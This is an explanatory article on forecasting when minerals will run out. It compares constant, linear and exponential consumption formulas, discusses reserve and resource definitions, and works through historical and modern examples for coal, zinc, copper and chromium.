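# Forecasting when minerals will run out: linear and exponential consumption scenarios

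## What an exhaustion date says

A mineral exhaustion date is an estimate of the year in which mining will have removed all of a given stock of a mineral, such as the copper in the world's known deposits or the coal under Great Britain. *The Coal Question* (1865), by the English economist William Stanley Jevons, lists an estimate from 1792 that the coalfield around Newcastle would last another 360 years. Such dates are easy to calculate, but people have argued for two centuries about what, if anything, follows from them.

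### The basic calculation

A forecaster needs the size of the stock, the amount that mines take out of it in the first year, and a rule for how that amount changes afterwards. Write $S$ for the stock and $C_1, C_2, \dots$ for extraction in each year. The stock runs out in year $T$, when the running total catches up with it:

$$C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_T = S$$

Suppose 1,000 million tonnes of a metal remain at the start of 2027 and mines extract 20 million tonnes every year (constant consumption). After ten years, 800 million tonnes remain, and after twenty-five, 500 million. Mines extract the last tonne at the end of 2076, after fifty years.

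The remaining stock in this example falls in a straight line, so some authors call this "linear depletion". The term is easy to confuse with linear growth, in which annual consumption rises by the same amount each year: 20 million tonnes, then 20.4, then 20.8. Under exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage each year. At 2 percent, consumption would be 20 million tonnes, then 20.4, then 20.81, and the two kinds of growth would be indistinguishable in the data for some years. After thirty years, annual consumption would be 32 million tonnes under linear growth and about 36 million under exponential growth.

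The fifty years in the example are the static index, which is the stock divided by current annual extraction. When the stock is reserves, the known deposits that are profitable to extract with present technology and prices, the index is also called the reserves-to-production ratio.

Extraction here means primary production, which is newly mined metal, not metal recovered from scrap. *Imperfect Measures*, a 2001 draft chapter from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), points out that only primary production depletes reserves. If manufacturers use 25 million tonnes of a metal in a year and 5 million come from scrap, the stock in the ground shrinks by 20 million.

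Stock and extraction also have to be in the same units. Mining companies count tonnes of ore, which is rock they can mine at a profit. The amount of metal in it depends on the grade, the metal's share of the ore by weight. The mineral economist David Humphreys (2013), in *Long-run availability of mineral commodities*, gives figures for Palabora, a South African copper mine. At start-up in 1966 the mine had 259 million tonnes of ore at 0.69 percent copper, or 1.79 million tonnes of copper, and an expected life of 24 years. By 2003 the estimate had risen to 1,133 million tonnes of ore. The average grade had fallen to 0.567 percent, but the ore held 6.43 million tonnes of copper, and the expected life from start-up had risen to 58 years. Better geological knowledge and working practices meant that more of the rock counted as ore. The expected exhaustion date therefore moved from 1990 to 2024.

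### Why the date is conditional

An exhaustion date depends on assumptions about the stock and the rate of extraction. If the stock is 1,000 million tonnes and extraction stays at 20 million tonnes a year, the metal will last fifty years. That conditional statement is true by arithmetic, and a person can assert it while being quite sure that extraction will not stay at that rate.

The Newcastle estimates that Jevons collected show how much an exhaustion date depends on the assumed rate of consumption. In 1830 Hugh Taylor put the field's coal at 6,046 million tons, assumed consumption of 3.5 million tons a year, and calculated that it would last 1,727 years. In 1854 T. Y. Hall started from 5,122 million tons, only 15 percent less, and calculated 365 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from annual consumption, which Hall put at 14 million tons. Jevons called such figures "compendious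 statements" of how many times the coal in the ground exceeded one year's output, and refused to call them estimates of duration.

The exhaustion date depends at least as much on which stock is counted. At current production, copper reserves would last about 40 years, while all the copper in the Earth's crust would last some 84 million years (Tilton, 2019, *Our mental models of mineral depletion*).

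A conditional forecast can also be evidence against the growth it assumes, and Jevons used his this way. He assumed that British coal consumption would keep growing at 3.5 percent a year from 83.6 million tons in 1861. It would then reach 2,607 million tons a year in 1961, and total roughly 100,000 million tons over 110 years. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had about 83,000 million tons of coal down to 4,000 feet. Jevons concluded that the growth could not last, and that the check to it would become perceptible within a hundred years. He wrote that he was "far from asserting" that Britain would dig to 4,000 feet within little more than a century.

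Readers tend to forget that an exhaustion date depends on an assumption about future consumption. The best-known case is the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues. Its table of reserve lifetimes included a static index of 31 years for petroleum, which assumed the current rate of use. The book warned that the graphs from its computer model were "not exact predictions". According to a review on the website of the French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici, people in France often say that the Club of Rome predicted the end of oil for 2000, and dismiss the book because oil did not run out. The table contained no such forecast. But *The Limits to Growth* may have encouraged the misreading, because it called the static index misleading and offered another that it said gave the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued. "Probable" is a strong word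 for a result that depends on that condition.

### Exhaustion, peaks and supply gaps

Taken literally, the date in the basic calculation marks physical exhaustion, when the whole of the chosen stock has been extracted. Very few careful writers expect this to happen. Jevons mocked the idea that the seams would one day be "swept clean like a coal-cellar" and called Britain's mines literally inexhaustible. He feared that coal would become expensive. Tilton, in *On Borrowed Time?*, a lecture text from the early 2000s, calls this economic depletion, in which extraction becomes so costly that use stops, although material remains in the ground.

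*The Limits to Growth* illustrates the difference with chromium. It calculated that the world's reserves would last 420 years at constant use and 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. It then ran a model in which falling ore quality raised costs and high prices pushed buyers toward substitutes. In the model, use grew, peaked and declined. After 125 years mining had nearly stopped, with about 5 percent of the original chromium still in the ground because it was too expensive to mine.

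The turning point in that run is a production peak, the year of highest output before a lasting decline. M. King Hubbert made the idea famous by applying it to oil in the 1950s. A peak comes well before exhaustion. If output falls as gradually as it rose, half the stock remains at the peak. The basic calculation has no such peak. With constant consumption, output stays level and then stops abruptly, and with linear or exponential growth, output is highest in the last full year. No mining industry behaves like that, which is a good reason to treat the end date as a measure of pressure on the stock and not as a description of how production will end.

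Mineral output can peak because demand falls or because deposits are running out, and it is hard to tell which without looking at prices. Humphreys mentions a 2007 study by Ugo Bardi and Marco Pagani that found clear signs of a past peak in 11 of 57 mineral commodities, including lead and phosphate rock, but notes that the analysis made no explicit reference to prices. *Future availability*, an article on metal supply, also objects that pessimistic forecasts of this type treat known reserves as all there is, although exploration around existing mines keeps adding to those reserves.

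A supply gap is a period of a few months or years when mines and smelters cannot meet demand, for reasons that have little to do with how much mineral the Earth holds. Tilton lists wars, embargoes, cartels, strikes, accidents, surges in demand and too little investment in new mines. His examples include the oil embargo of 1973 and the Chinese boom of the early 2000s. These shortages are common and painful, but they rarely last more than a few years, because high prices bring in new supply and lead buyers to switch to alternatives. Shortages from depletion would last far longer, possibly forever, but Tilton finds it hard to identify any in the past.

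The supply of a mineral can be disrupted even when its static index is long. Humphreys's table for 2011 shows reserves of rare earths, a group of metals with many uses in high technology, equal to 846 years of production, but buyers faced a supply disruption at about that time. An expert quoted in Mining Technology's *Mined into Extinction* cites that episode and considers disruption a more immediate concern than running out.

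### From British coal to the present dispute

The choice between linear and exponential growth first arose in forecasts of how long British coal would last. In 1863 the industrialist William Armstrong told the British Association that the country's 80,000 million tons would last 930 years at the current rate of use. If use rose every year by 2.75 million tons, as it recently had, they would last only 212. Jevons agreed with almost everything in the address except this fixed yearly increase. He argued that nations grow by multiplication, with each generation adding in proportion to what is already there, so the additions get larger. At his growth rate of 3.5 percent a year, the coal would last little more than a century.

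The American conservation movement used similar calculations around 1900. IIED's *Evolving Concerns*, another chapter of the 2001 draft, quotes one of the movement's leaders, Gifford Pinchot, who estimated in 1910 that the country's anthracite would last fifty years and its bituminous coal less than two hundred. *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931), by the American economist Harold Hotelling, starts from this movement and the widespread feeling that minerals were too cheap and that the present generation was using them up too fast. Hotelling asked how a profit-seeking owner would spread a mine's output over time. An owner who sells a tonne today cannot sell it later, so the profit given up, which economists now call user cost, is part of the cost of extraction. From this, Hotelling derived a rule for how the value of minerals in the ground should rise. Few economists took notice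 of the article until the 1960s.

By then others had begun to question the premise of growing scarcity. In 1963 Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse examined the years from 1870 to 1957 and found that minerals had become more available in economic terms even as their use grew rapidly. They credited technology. Nine years later, *The Limits to Growth* warned of growing scarcity. Within two years oil prices had tripled and the prices of many metals had risen sharply. A cartel, an embargo and an economic boom caused the increases, but many people took them as the first sign of depletion.

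The quarrel that followed led the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon to bet on whether the price of a bundle of raw materials would rise or fall over a decade. Pfeiffer, in *Peak everything*, traces the bet to the same worries about limits. Real prices of oil and many other minerals fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Fear of exhaustion faded, and many pessimists turned their attention to the pollution that mining causes. Humphreys describes how talk of "peak" minerals accompanied the commodity boom of the 2000s.

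### Fixed stock and opportunity cost

John Tilton, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, thinks the dispute has lasted so long partly because the two sides mean different things by "running out."

On what Tilton calls the fixed-stock view, the Earth is finite, so the amount of any mineral in it is finite too. Demand is a flow that continues year after year, so it must eventually use up the fixed stock. The only open question is when, so people who reason this way want an exhaustion date. This is the more popular of the two views, and Tilton attributes its popularity to its simple and persuasive logic. It underlies *The Limits to Growth* and is still current. Uppsala University's *How long will the Earth's metals and minerals last?* (2025) opens by stating that all limited natural resources will be used up sooner or later.

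The opportunity-cost view measures scarcity by what society must give up to obtain one more unit, usually estimated by the price after inflation. Aluminium's real price has fallen since 1900, so by this standard it has become less scarce, even though the world has mined far more of it. Depletion still pushes costs up, because companies tend to work the easy deposits first, and poorer or more remote ones cost more to mine. But new technology lowers costs, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Depletion may therefore never cause a shortage. If it does, prices will climb for decades beforehand, whereas the fixed-stock view allows for no sign of trouble until the day the mineral runs out.

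The minerals of concern also differ between the two views. Zinc seems endangered if we count stocks, because its static index is short. Indium is more of a concern if we consider costs. Producers now obtain it cheaply as a by-product of other metals, but if demand outgrew that source, they would have to mine indium for its own sake at a much higher cost.

Tilton writes that the pessimists are often geologists and other scientists, and the optimists are often economists. Economists point to a century in which rising prices led to exploration, substitutes and better methods. Geologists know how unevenly metals are concentrated in the earth's crust. Brian Skinner of Yale has argued that once the rich copper ores are gone, extracting copper from ordinary silicate rock could take ten to a hundred times as much energy. His argument is about cost, so it fits the opportunity-cost view. Someone who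 rejects the idea of a fixed stock can still expect minerals to become ruinously expensive.

Tilton favours the opportunity-cost view, and a later chapter of the IIED draft reports a growing consensus among informed members of both camps that the idea of a fixed stock should be abandoned. Defenders of the idea accept that minerals too expensive to extract are of no use to anyone, and they propose to count only what people will ever be able to recover at a profit. They maintain that this amount is fixed and lies somewhere between reserves, which are too small a figure, and the content of the whole crust, which is far too large.

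## Choosing the stock: reserves, resources or the whole crust

A forecaster who treats a mineral as a fixed stock has to decide how large the stock is. For zinc, the smallest common figure is 240 million tonnes and the largest is about 2,200 trillion tonnes. At the 2025 rate of mining, the smaller stock would last 18 years and the larger one 170 million years. Both figures are reasonable estimates of different quantities, which geologists distinguish using a standard diagram.

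### The McKelvey diagram

The diagram takes its name from Vincent McKelvey, who directed the US Geological Survey (USGS) in the 1970s. It is a box in which geologists' certainty that the mineral exists increases toward the left and the profitability of extraction increases toward the top. USGS and the US Bureau of Mines agreed on a common classification in 1976 and revised it in 1980. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) still uses the revised definitions.

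In these definitions, a resource is a concentration of material in or on the Earth's crust that is, or may become, economic to extract. Resources are identified if geologists have specific evidence of their location, grade and quantity. Identified resources are measured if drill holes and samples are close enough to establish the deposit's size and shape, and indicated if the holes are farther apart but still close enough to assume that the deposit continues between them. Inferred resources extend beyond that evidence, sometimes without any samples. Undiscovered resources are hypothetical if geologists expect them in a known mining district, and speculative if they may lie in unexplored areas or in types of deposit whose value nobody has recognised yet.

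Reserves sit in the top left corner of the box. They are the part of the measured and indicated resources that could be mined economically at the time of the estimate, whether or not a mine exists. A fall in price can move a deposit down the box and out of reserves, and more drilling can move a deposit to the left.

Some rock is too poor to count even as potentially economic. USGS calls it "other occurrences" and places it outside resources, but says the boundary is uncertain. The official diagram does not separately show crustal content, which is all of an element in the crust at any concentration. IIED adds it as a larger box around reserves and resources.

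### Estimating reserves, resources and crustal content

To estimate reserves, a mining company analyses rock from its drill holes and calculates the deposit's tonnage and grade. It then chooses a cut-off grade, below which the rock is not worth processing, and studies whether it could mine the rest at a profit. Arndt, Fontboté and colleagues (2017) explain in *Future Global Mineral Resources* that under the Australasian JORC code, one of several national standards, a company can report an ore reserve only after a mining feasibility study. A "Competent Person", who must be an experienced geoscientist and belong to a professional body, has to confirm the figure and is legally liable for it.

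World totals are much less rigorous. USGS compiles them from national governments' estimates and, where there are none, from company reports, academic articles and trade journals, without measuring any deposits itself. It carries some figures forward for years for lack of new information, and gets others by subtracting production from an old estimate. In the latest compilation, *Zinc* (Tolcin, 2026) gives world reserves of 240 million tonnes and 2025 mine production of 13 million tonnes, so the static index is about 18 years.

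An index this short reflects how mining companies plan more than how much zinc there is. Drilling costs money now, and ore that a company will not mine for forty years earns nothing until then. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016) write in *Mineral Resources* that most companies drill out no more than 20 or 30 years' worth. Their paper compares forecasting from reserves to calculating how long the food in a refrigerator will last while its owner keeps restocking it.

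Tolcin puts identified zinc resources at 1.9 billion tonnes, or 146 years of production at the 2025 rate. Undiscovered resources can't be measured by drilling, so they need a different method. USGS geologists first collect the grades and tonnages of known deposits of one type. They then map the areas, called tracts, where the geology would allow deposits of that type to form. Finally, they estimate how many undiscovered deposits each tract contains, based on how densely such deposits occur in well-explored areas.

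The largest assessment of this kind, which USGS published in 2014, covers two types of copper deposit. The more important type, porphyry copper, consists of large bodies of low-grade ore that form around cooling magma. For South America, the assessment gives a 90 percent chance of at least 500 million tonnes of copper in undiscovered porphyry deposits and a 10 percent chance of at least 1,000 million. The mean estimate of undiscovered copper worldwide is 3,500 million tonnes for both types, in addition to 2,100 million tonnes in identified deposits. USGS publishes no estimate of undiscovered resources for most elements. Tolcin's resource figure for zinc covers only identified deposits.

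Even for known deposits, experts can disagree by a factor of four or more. Arndt and colleagues list estimates made in 2008 and 2009 that put the world's lithium resources at anywhere from 13.8 million to 64 million tonnes. They attribute the highest to an unusually optimistic view of one salt flat, the Salar de Atacama in Chile.

Crustal content is easier to estimate than either reserves or resources. Geologists multiply an element's average abundance by the mass of the crust, which IIED puts at 24 × 10^18 tonnes. Its figure for zinc implies an abundance of about 92 grams per tonne of rock:

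$$24 \times 10^{18}\ \text{t} \times 92\ \text{g/t} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{g} = 2.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{t}$$

The zinc in the Earth's crust would last 170 million years at the 2025 rate of production. But a mine would have to process about 11,000 tonnes of average rock to get one tonne of zinc. IIED doubts that crustal content is a useful guide to availability, because economic depletion would come first.

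### Estimates between reserves and crustal content

The simplest way to get a figure between these extremes is to multiply reserves. *The Limits to Growth* recalculated its reserve lifetimes with five times the known reserves. For zinc today, that would be 1,200 million tonnes, or 92 years of production. IIED calls such adjustments arbitrary, and no geological evidence favours five over three or ten. Multiplying also magnifies every revision. USGS (2025) put China's zinc reserves at 46 million tonnes, and the next edition raised them to 60 million based on company and government reports. This 14-million-tonne increase would add 70 million tonnes to a stock set at five times reserves.

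*An update on mineral depletion* (Henckens, 2017) uses estimates that start from the crust. It takes the "extractable global resources" of 65 minerals from a 2011 study by the UN Environment Programme's International Resource Panel. The idea is that people will only ever mine ore, which holds a tiny share of the metal in the ground. Theo Henckens, a Dutch chemical engineer, put that share at no more than 0.01 percent in an interview republished by KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute. He calculated that if consumption grew until 2050 and then levelled off, zinc would last 80 years, antimony 30 and copper 200.

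Working backwards from the 80 years gives the size of the zinc stock. If mines extracted 12 million tonnes in 2010 and then followed his path for 80 years, they would use up about 2.5 billion tonnes, only a third more than the identified resources that Tolcin lists.

| Stock of zinc | Million tonnes | Static index at 2025 production |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 240 | 18 years |
| Five times reserves | 1,200 | 92 years |
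| Identified resources | 1,900 | 146 years |
| Extractable resources, worked back from Henckens | about 2,500 | about 190 years |
| Crustal content | 2,200,000,000 | 170 million years |

This type of estimate depends on how much of the crust's metal is in ore and how deep people will mine, and neither is well known. Based on figures from Arndt and colleagues, the top kilometre of the continental crust weighs about 0.44 × 10^18 tonnes. At 92 grams of zinc per tonne, it contains about 40 trillion tonnes of zinc. If 0.01 percent of that is in ore, the stock is 4 billion tonnes, or 12 billion if mines could reach three kilometres.

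Henckens's figure of 200 years for copper raises a further doubt, because it implies a stock of nearly 10 billion tonnes, which is more than 0.01 percent of the copper in the top three kilometres of the crust. The ore share therefore cannot be the only basis for the estimates. When Henckens tried a stock ten times as large, he found that industrial countries would still have to cut their use of zinc, antimony, gold, molybdenum and rhenium drastically to leave enough for future generations.

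### The case for a much larger stock

Arndt and colleagues, six geologists with experience in ore research and mining, think that most estimates of resources are far too low. Their main argument is that many deeper deposits remain to be found. Explorers have found the vast majority of mined deposits at the surface or in the top 300 metres, although mines can now operate two or three kilometres down. The 2014 copper assessment covered porphyry deposits only in the top kilometre. Many of these deposits form two kilometres down or deeper, so there should be plenty that erosion has not yet brought near the surface.

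To estimate how many, they use a computer model that Stephen Kesler, one of the six, published with Bruce Wilkinson in 2008. In the model, porphyry copper deposits form two kilometres down, and uplift and burial then move them up or down over millions of years. Kesler and Wilkinson compared the ages of the model's near-surface deposits with the ages of real ones. They estimated that the top 3.3 kilometres hold 89 billion tonnes of copper at grades similar to those mined today.

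These 89 billion tonnes are about nine times the copper stock implied by Henckens's figures. Arndt and colleagues use an average of 28 grams of copper per tonne for the upper continental crust, so the top 3.3 kilometres should hold about 40 trillion tonnes of copper. The 89 billion tonnes are 0.2 percent of that, or twenty times the maximum share that Henckens mentioned.

Neither share comes from direct measurement. Meinert and colleagues, who also reject forecasts of imminent exhaustion, call the drifting-deposit model "largely hypothetical". Geologists can check the model's predictions about the ages of deposits near the surface. But the model cannot show that companies will find deposits under a kilometre or more of barren rock, or what the search will cost.

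The article itself cautiously concludes that supplies will remain adequate "for the foreseeable future". The University of Geneva's press release, *Mineral resource exhaustion is just a myth* (2017), goes further, stating that resources will last "at least many centuries", given a major effort in exploration along with conservation and recycling. Arndt and colleagues did their calculations for copper. They write that the long-term picture for most other metals is "probably similar", but they do not calculate it for zinc.

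The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. With ten times Henckens's stock, zinc would last around 650 years even on his own growth path. This is consistent with the press release's claim of many centuries, but it is less than the thousand years Henckens requires for a sustainable rate of extraction. The size of the stock matters more for copper, because Henckens does not include it among the metals that would still need drastic cuts if the stock were ten times as large.

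### The mineralogical barrier

All the intermediate estimates assume that ore differs enough from ordinary rock to be counted separately. Brian Skinner, the Yale geologist who warned about how much energy it would take to mine common rock, gave a reason for this. In copper ore, most of the metal is in sulphide minerals. A mill can crush the rock, float off the sulphide grains and send only this concentrate to the smelter, which saves a great deal of energy. In ordinary rock, Skinner argued, copper atoms replace other atoms inside silicate minerals. There are no copper grains to separate, so a plant would have to break down the silicates. He called the grade at which copper shifts from sulphides to silicates the mineralogical barrier.

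Skinner also suggested that the distribution of scarce metals has two peaks. A plot of the amount of copper in the crust against its concentration would show a huge peak for ordinary rock, a small one for ore, and very little in between. Iron and aluminium are exceptions because they make up so much of the crust. For a metal with two peaks, the ore is a natural choice of stock, and costs jump when it is gone. *The set-up of an international agreement on the conservation and sustainable use* (Henckens, Driessen and colleagues, 2016) defines depletion similarly, as the point when the enriched deposits are gone and the mineral becomes much more expensive.

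The opposing view goes back to S. G. Lasky, who studied ore deposits around 1950 and found that tonnage rises exponentially as grade falls in equal steps. IIED's *The Uncertain Future* illustrates the rule with invented numbers. If ore with at least 1 percent copper would last 10 years, ore with at least 0.5 percent might last 200, and ore with at least 0.3 percent a thousand. When the distribution of metal by grade has a single peak like this, there is always more metal at a slightly lower grade. But nearly all the data come from working mines, which seldom record rock that is too poor to sell, and future supply will have to come largely from such rock.

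Arndt and colleagues took thousands of chemical analyses of ordinary rocks, soils and stream sediments from three databases, one Finnish and the others international or American, and plotted how much copper occurs at each concentration. They found copper at the concentrations where Skinner had proposed a trough. Between 1.5 and 4.6 percent of the samples, depending on the database, contained more than 150 grams of copper per tonne, about five times the average for the upper crust. If the crust as a whole is similar, the top 3.3 kilometres contains about 10 trillion tonnes of copper in rock above that concentration.

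Arndt and colleagues also dispute Skinner's mineralogy. Early studies found copper in silicates, but later work with finer instruments showed that unaltered silicates contain very little of it. Most of the copper in the igneous rocks studied is in small grains of sulphide or native copper. They expect the same of sedimentary and metamorphic rocks, but have no data for them.

This is a serious objection to a sharp barrier for copper, but it does not make poor rock cheap to mine. The low-grade samples average roughly 300 grams of copper per tonne, so a mine would have to crush over 3,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. The figure is about 450 tonnes at Aitik in Sweden, which operates profitably at a very low grade of 0.22 percent. Crushing and grinding already use much of a mine's energy, so costs could rise steeply even without a barrier. If there is no trough, however, the amount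 of ore depends on what buyers will pay, and no single number can be treated as the fixed stock.

### Which stock for which horizon

Reserves are the most useful stock for forecasts of the next ten or twenty years. Companies have already drilled them, and a deposit discovered today is unlikely to add supply in that period because a new mine often takes 10 to 20 years or more to open. Forecasters can use reserves to check whether mines now open or in preparation will cover demand. Reserves are a poor basis for an exhaustion date because companies will nearly always have drilled more by then.

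Identified resources suit a forecast to about 2050 or somewhat later. Geologists know where these deposits are, though extracting some of the metal will require higher prices or better technology. A forecaster can add some undiscovered resources, but not all. Meinert and colleagues expect that by 2050 explorers will have found and characterised about 1,100 million of the 3,500 million tonnes of undiscovered copper in the 2014 assessment.

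A forecast beyond a century has to include undiscovered deposits, using either rough estimates like UNEP's or larger ones like that of Arndt and colleagues. Calculating a depletion date from each is better than picking one, because the evidence does not settle which is right and the dates differ by centuries. The total amount in the crust is useful only as an upper limit, whatever period the forecast covers.

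### Traps in the data

The meaning of "reserves" varies between tables. Older USGS editions also published a "reserve base", which includes marginal and some uneconomic deposits, so combining the two series shows a change in the stock that never happened. Australia's national inventory includes measured and indicated resources that no company has shown to be ore. USGS therefore lists 64 million tonnes of zinc reserves for Australia, of which only 19 million meet the JORC standard. Using the stricter figure reduces the world total to 195 million tonnes and shortens the static index from 18 years to 15.

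Some writers also use "reserves" and "resources" interchangeably. In 2012 the BBC published a chart of "estimated remaining world supplies" that showed copper running out in 32 years, a figure based on reserves. Arndt and colleagues criticise the chart at length, but at one point they call 2.1 billion tonnes of identified copper resources "known reserves".

Ore and metal are also easy to confuse. IIED's reserve table for the late 1990s measures aluminium in tonnes of bauxite, its ore. It lists 25 billion tonnes of reserves and 124 million tonnes of annual production, which gives a lifetime of 202 years. IIED's table of crustal content lists annual production as 22.4 million tonnes of metal. Mistakenly dividing the bauxite reserves by the metal production gives more than 1,100 years. For Russia, USGS warns that it is sometimes unclear whether a reserve figure refers to ore or to the mineral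 in it.

Resource figures usually count all the metal in the ground, while reserves include only what a mine can recover. Meinert and colleagues report that about 2,000 million of the 3,500 million tonnes of undiscovered copper would be economic to recover at present prices and with present technology. A static index based on resources is therefore too long unless the forecaster first subtracts the metal that would not be recovered.

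IIED's figure for the nickel content of the crust, 2.1 × 10^12 tonnes, is probably a thousand times too low. It implies less than a tenth of a gram of nickel per tonne of rock, whereas geochemists put the abundance at tens of grams per tonne.

Finally, some countries are missing from the reserve totals. Bolivia mined 500,000 tonnes of zinc in 2025, more than Russia, but USGS has no reserve figure for it. The static index therefore includes Bolivia's production but none of its reserves. If Bolivia's reserves would last as long as the world average, including them would lengthen the index by less than a year.

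## Calculating the date with constant, linear and exponential consumption

For a given stock, the exhaustion date depends on how quickly mines extract it. Separate short formulas give the date when consumption is constant, grows linearly or grows exponentially. All three use the static index, $s$.

### The area under the curve

On a graph of annual consumption against time, the area under the curve between today and a later date is the total that mines extract in that period. The stock $S$ runs out at the time $T$ when this area equals $S$. If $C_0$ is annual consumption at the start, then $s = S/C_0$.

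With constant consumption, the curve is a level line and the area is a rectangle, $C_0$ high and $T$ wide. Setting $C_0T$ equal to $S$ gives

$$T = s$$

With linear growth, consumption rises each year by a fixed share $a$ of its starting level, so after $t$ years it is $C_0(1 + at)$. The area is now the same rectangle with a triangle on top. The triangle is $T$ wide and $aC_0T$ high:

$$C_0T + \tfrac{1}{2}aC_0T^2 = S$$

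Dividing by $C_0$ leaves a quadratic equation, $\tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + T = s$. Its positive solution is

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{1 + 2as} - 1}{a}$$

With exponential growth at a rate $r$, consumption after $t$ years is $C_0e^{rt}$, and finding the area takes an integral:

$$\int_0^T C_0e^{rt}\,dt = \frac{C_0}{r}\left(e^{rT} - 1\right) = S$$

Multiplying by $r/C_0$, adding 1 and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{r}$$

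For the metal in the first section's example, $s$ is 50, and constant consumption uses up the stock at the end of 2076. If consumption starts at the same 20 million tonnes but rises by 0.4 million tonnes every year, $a$ is 0.02 and the metal lasts 36.6 years, until 2063. If it rises by 2 percent every year, the metal lasts 34.7 years, until 2061. The comparison is fair because both paths start from the same consumption and, with $a$ equal to $r$, begin rising at the same speed.

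These formulas treat consumption as rising smoothly through the year. A forecaster who instead raises it once a year, by 2 percent each time, has to add up a series, and the exponential formula becomes

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{\ln(1 + r)}$$

With yearly compounding, the metal lasts 35.0 years instead of 34.7. Yearly compounding makes the estimated lifetime under exponential growth about 1 percent longer when growth is 2 percent, and about 5 percent longer when growth is 10 percent. For linear growth, the difference is never more than half a year. These differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty about the stock, but they explain why two authors with the same data can publish slightly different dates.

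### Where the exponential formula comes from

The exponential formula appears in a footnote to the table of reserve lifetimes in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. R. T. Robiscoe published a derivation in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1973. The physicist Albert Bartlett, who had not seen Robiscoe's article, derived it again a few years later. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) calls the result the "exponential expiration time".

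Bartlett recalled that when he first applied the formula to American coal, his new pocket calculator showed 44 years. This was so short that he suspected a typing error, and then a faulty calculator, but he got 44 again when he worked it out by hand with a table of logarithms. He later regretted leaving out of his article a table that converts a resource's lifetime at constant use into its lifetime at exponentially growing use. For instance, a resource that would last 300 years at constant use lasts 49 if use grows by 6 percent a year.

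Solving the formula for the static index also gives the reverse conversion, $s = (e^{rT} - 1)/r$, so a resource that would last 18 years at 5 percent growth would last about 30 at constant use. This helps in checking published tables, because it recovers the static index that an author must have started from.

Bartlett assumed that consumption grows at a steady rate until the last of the resource is gone and then drops to zero. He thought the calculation worth doing because continual growth was the declared aim of business and government. He also warned that the results "are not predictions of the future" and that no real industry would follow such a path. An economist at his university told him the article was "all wrong", but when Bartlett asked for specific errors, the economist only repeated the remark. The algebra is correct, but an economist can reasonably dispute the assumption that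 the stock is fixed or that growth continues whatever happens to the price.

The formula also works for shrinking consumption, unless consumption falls each year by a fraction equal to $1/s$ or more. The term inside the logarithm is then zero or negative and the formula gives no date, because the stock never runs out. With a static index of 50, this threshold is a decline of 2 percent a year. After fifty years of that decline, annual extraction and the remaining stock would both be 37 percent of their original amounts, so the static index would still be 50. Bartlett developed this idea in a 1986 paper as a way for a country to make its minerals last forever.

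Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, applied the same formula to deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. They estimated that the oceans hold enough for 15.8 trillion exajoules of energy, while current energy production is 633 exajoules a year. At that rate, the deuterium would last 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, it would last about 680 years. At 15 percent, the recent growth rate of electricity use by artificial intelligence, it would last about 147 years. The last figure is an extreme case because it applies that growth rate to all energy use, while artificial intelligence used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024.

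### Chromium

The 420 and 95 years that *The Limits to Growth* gave for chromium come from reserves of about 775 million tonnes, extraction of 1.85 million tonnes a year and growth of 2.6 percent a year. The exponential formula gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + 0.026 \times 420)}{0.026} = \frac{\ln 11.92}{0.026} \approx 95 \text{ years}$$

The book contains no date for linear growth. If consumption had instead risen every year by 2.6 percent of its starting level, or about 48,000 tonnes, the reserves would have lasted

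$$T = \frac{\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.026 \times 420} - 1}{0.026} = \frac{4.78 - 1}{0.026} \approx 145 \text{ years}$$

In the exponential scenario, the first half of the chromium lasts 72 years and the second half only 23. By the end, mines are extracting 22 million tonnes a year, compared with 8.8 million at the end of the linear scenario.

Multiplying the reserves by five adds 3,100 million tonnes. At constant consumption, this raises the static index by 1,680 years, to 2,100. With linear growth, it extends the time to exhaustion by about 220 years, from 145 to about 365, and with exponential growth by 59 years, from 95 to 154.

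Growth in consumption also makes the static index fall by much more than one year each year. At 2.6 percent annual growth, chromium consumption doubles in 27 years. By then, mines have extracted only about 9 percent of the reserves, but the static index has fallen from 420 years to 191.

Something similar happened with British coal. In *Our Coal Resources at the Close of the Nineteenth Century* (1897), Hull recalled that his 1859 estimate of 79,843 million tons had seemed reassuring, because that much coal would last nearly a thousand years at the output of the time. A Royal Commission later found even more coal. But annual output had nearly doubled since the commission first met, and Hull no longer found its estimate reassuring.

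That commission, which reported in 1871, put dates for linear and exponential growth side by side. According to The Spectator's *The Exhaustion of Coal*, it estimated that 146,480 million tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. The coal would last 110 years if consumption kept growing at its current rate, and 276 years if consumption rose by 3 million tons every year. (A third estimate, 360 years, assumed that growth would slow down.)

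The formulas come close to both dates. Hull put output at about 100 million tons when the commission first met in 1866, which makes the static index 1,465 years. A yearly increase of 3 million tons shortens this to 281 years, and growth of 3.5 percent, the rate Jevons used, shortens it to 113. Output had risen by 1871, which would make these periods slightly shorter.

Woodward's *Review of Report of the Commissioners* cited only the 276-year figure, describing it as a careful estimate from the growth of the previous fourteen years and calling it "sufficiently alarming". With the same coal and the same recent history, a forecaster who extended the yearly percentage increase instead of the yearly increase in tons got 110 years.

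### When the growth path matters

For gold, linear and exponential growth give almost the same result. The 1972 table lists a static index of 11 years and growth of 4.1 percent, so gold would run out in 9.2 years with linear growth and 9.1 years with exponential growth. The results are close because consumption has little time to diverge. By the end, it is 38 percent above its starting level with linear growth and 45 percent above it with exponential growth.

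The other extreme is to count all the copper in the Earth's crust. According to IIED's table of crustal content, this copper would last 124 million years at the production rate of the late 1990s. If production grew exponentially by 2 percent a year, the copper would last 736 years. If production instead grew linearly, each year by 2 percent of the initial amount, it would last about 111,000 years.

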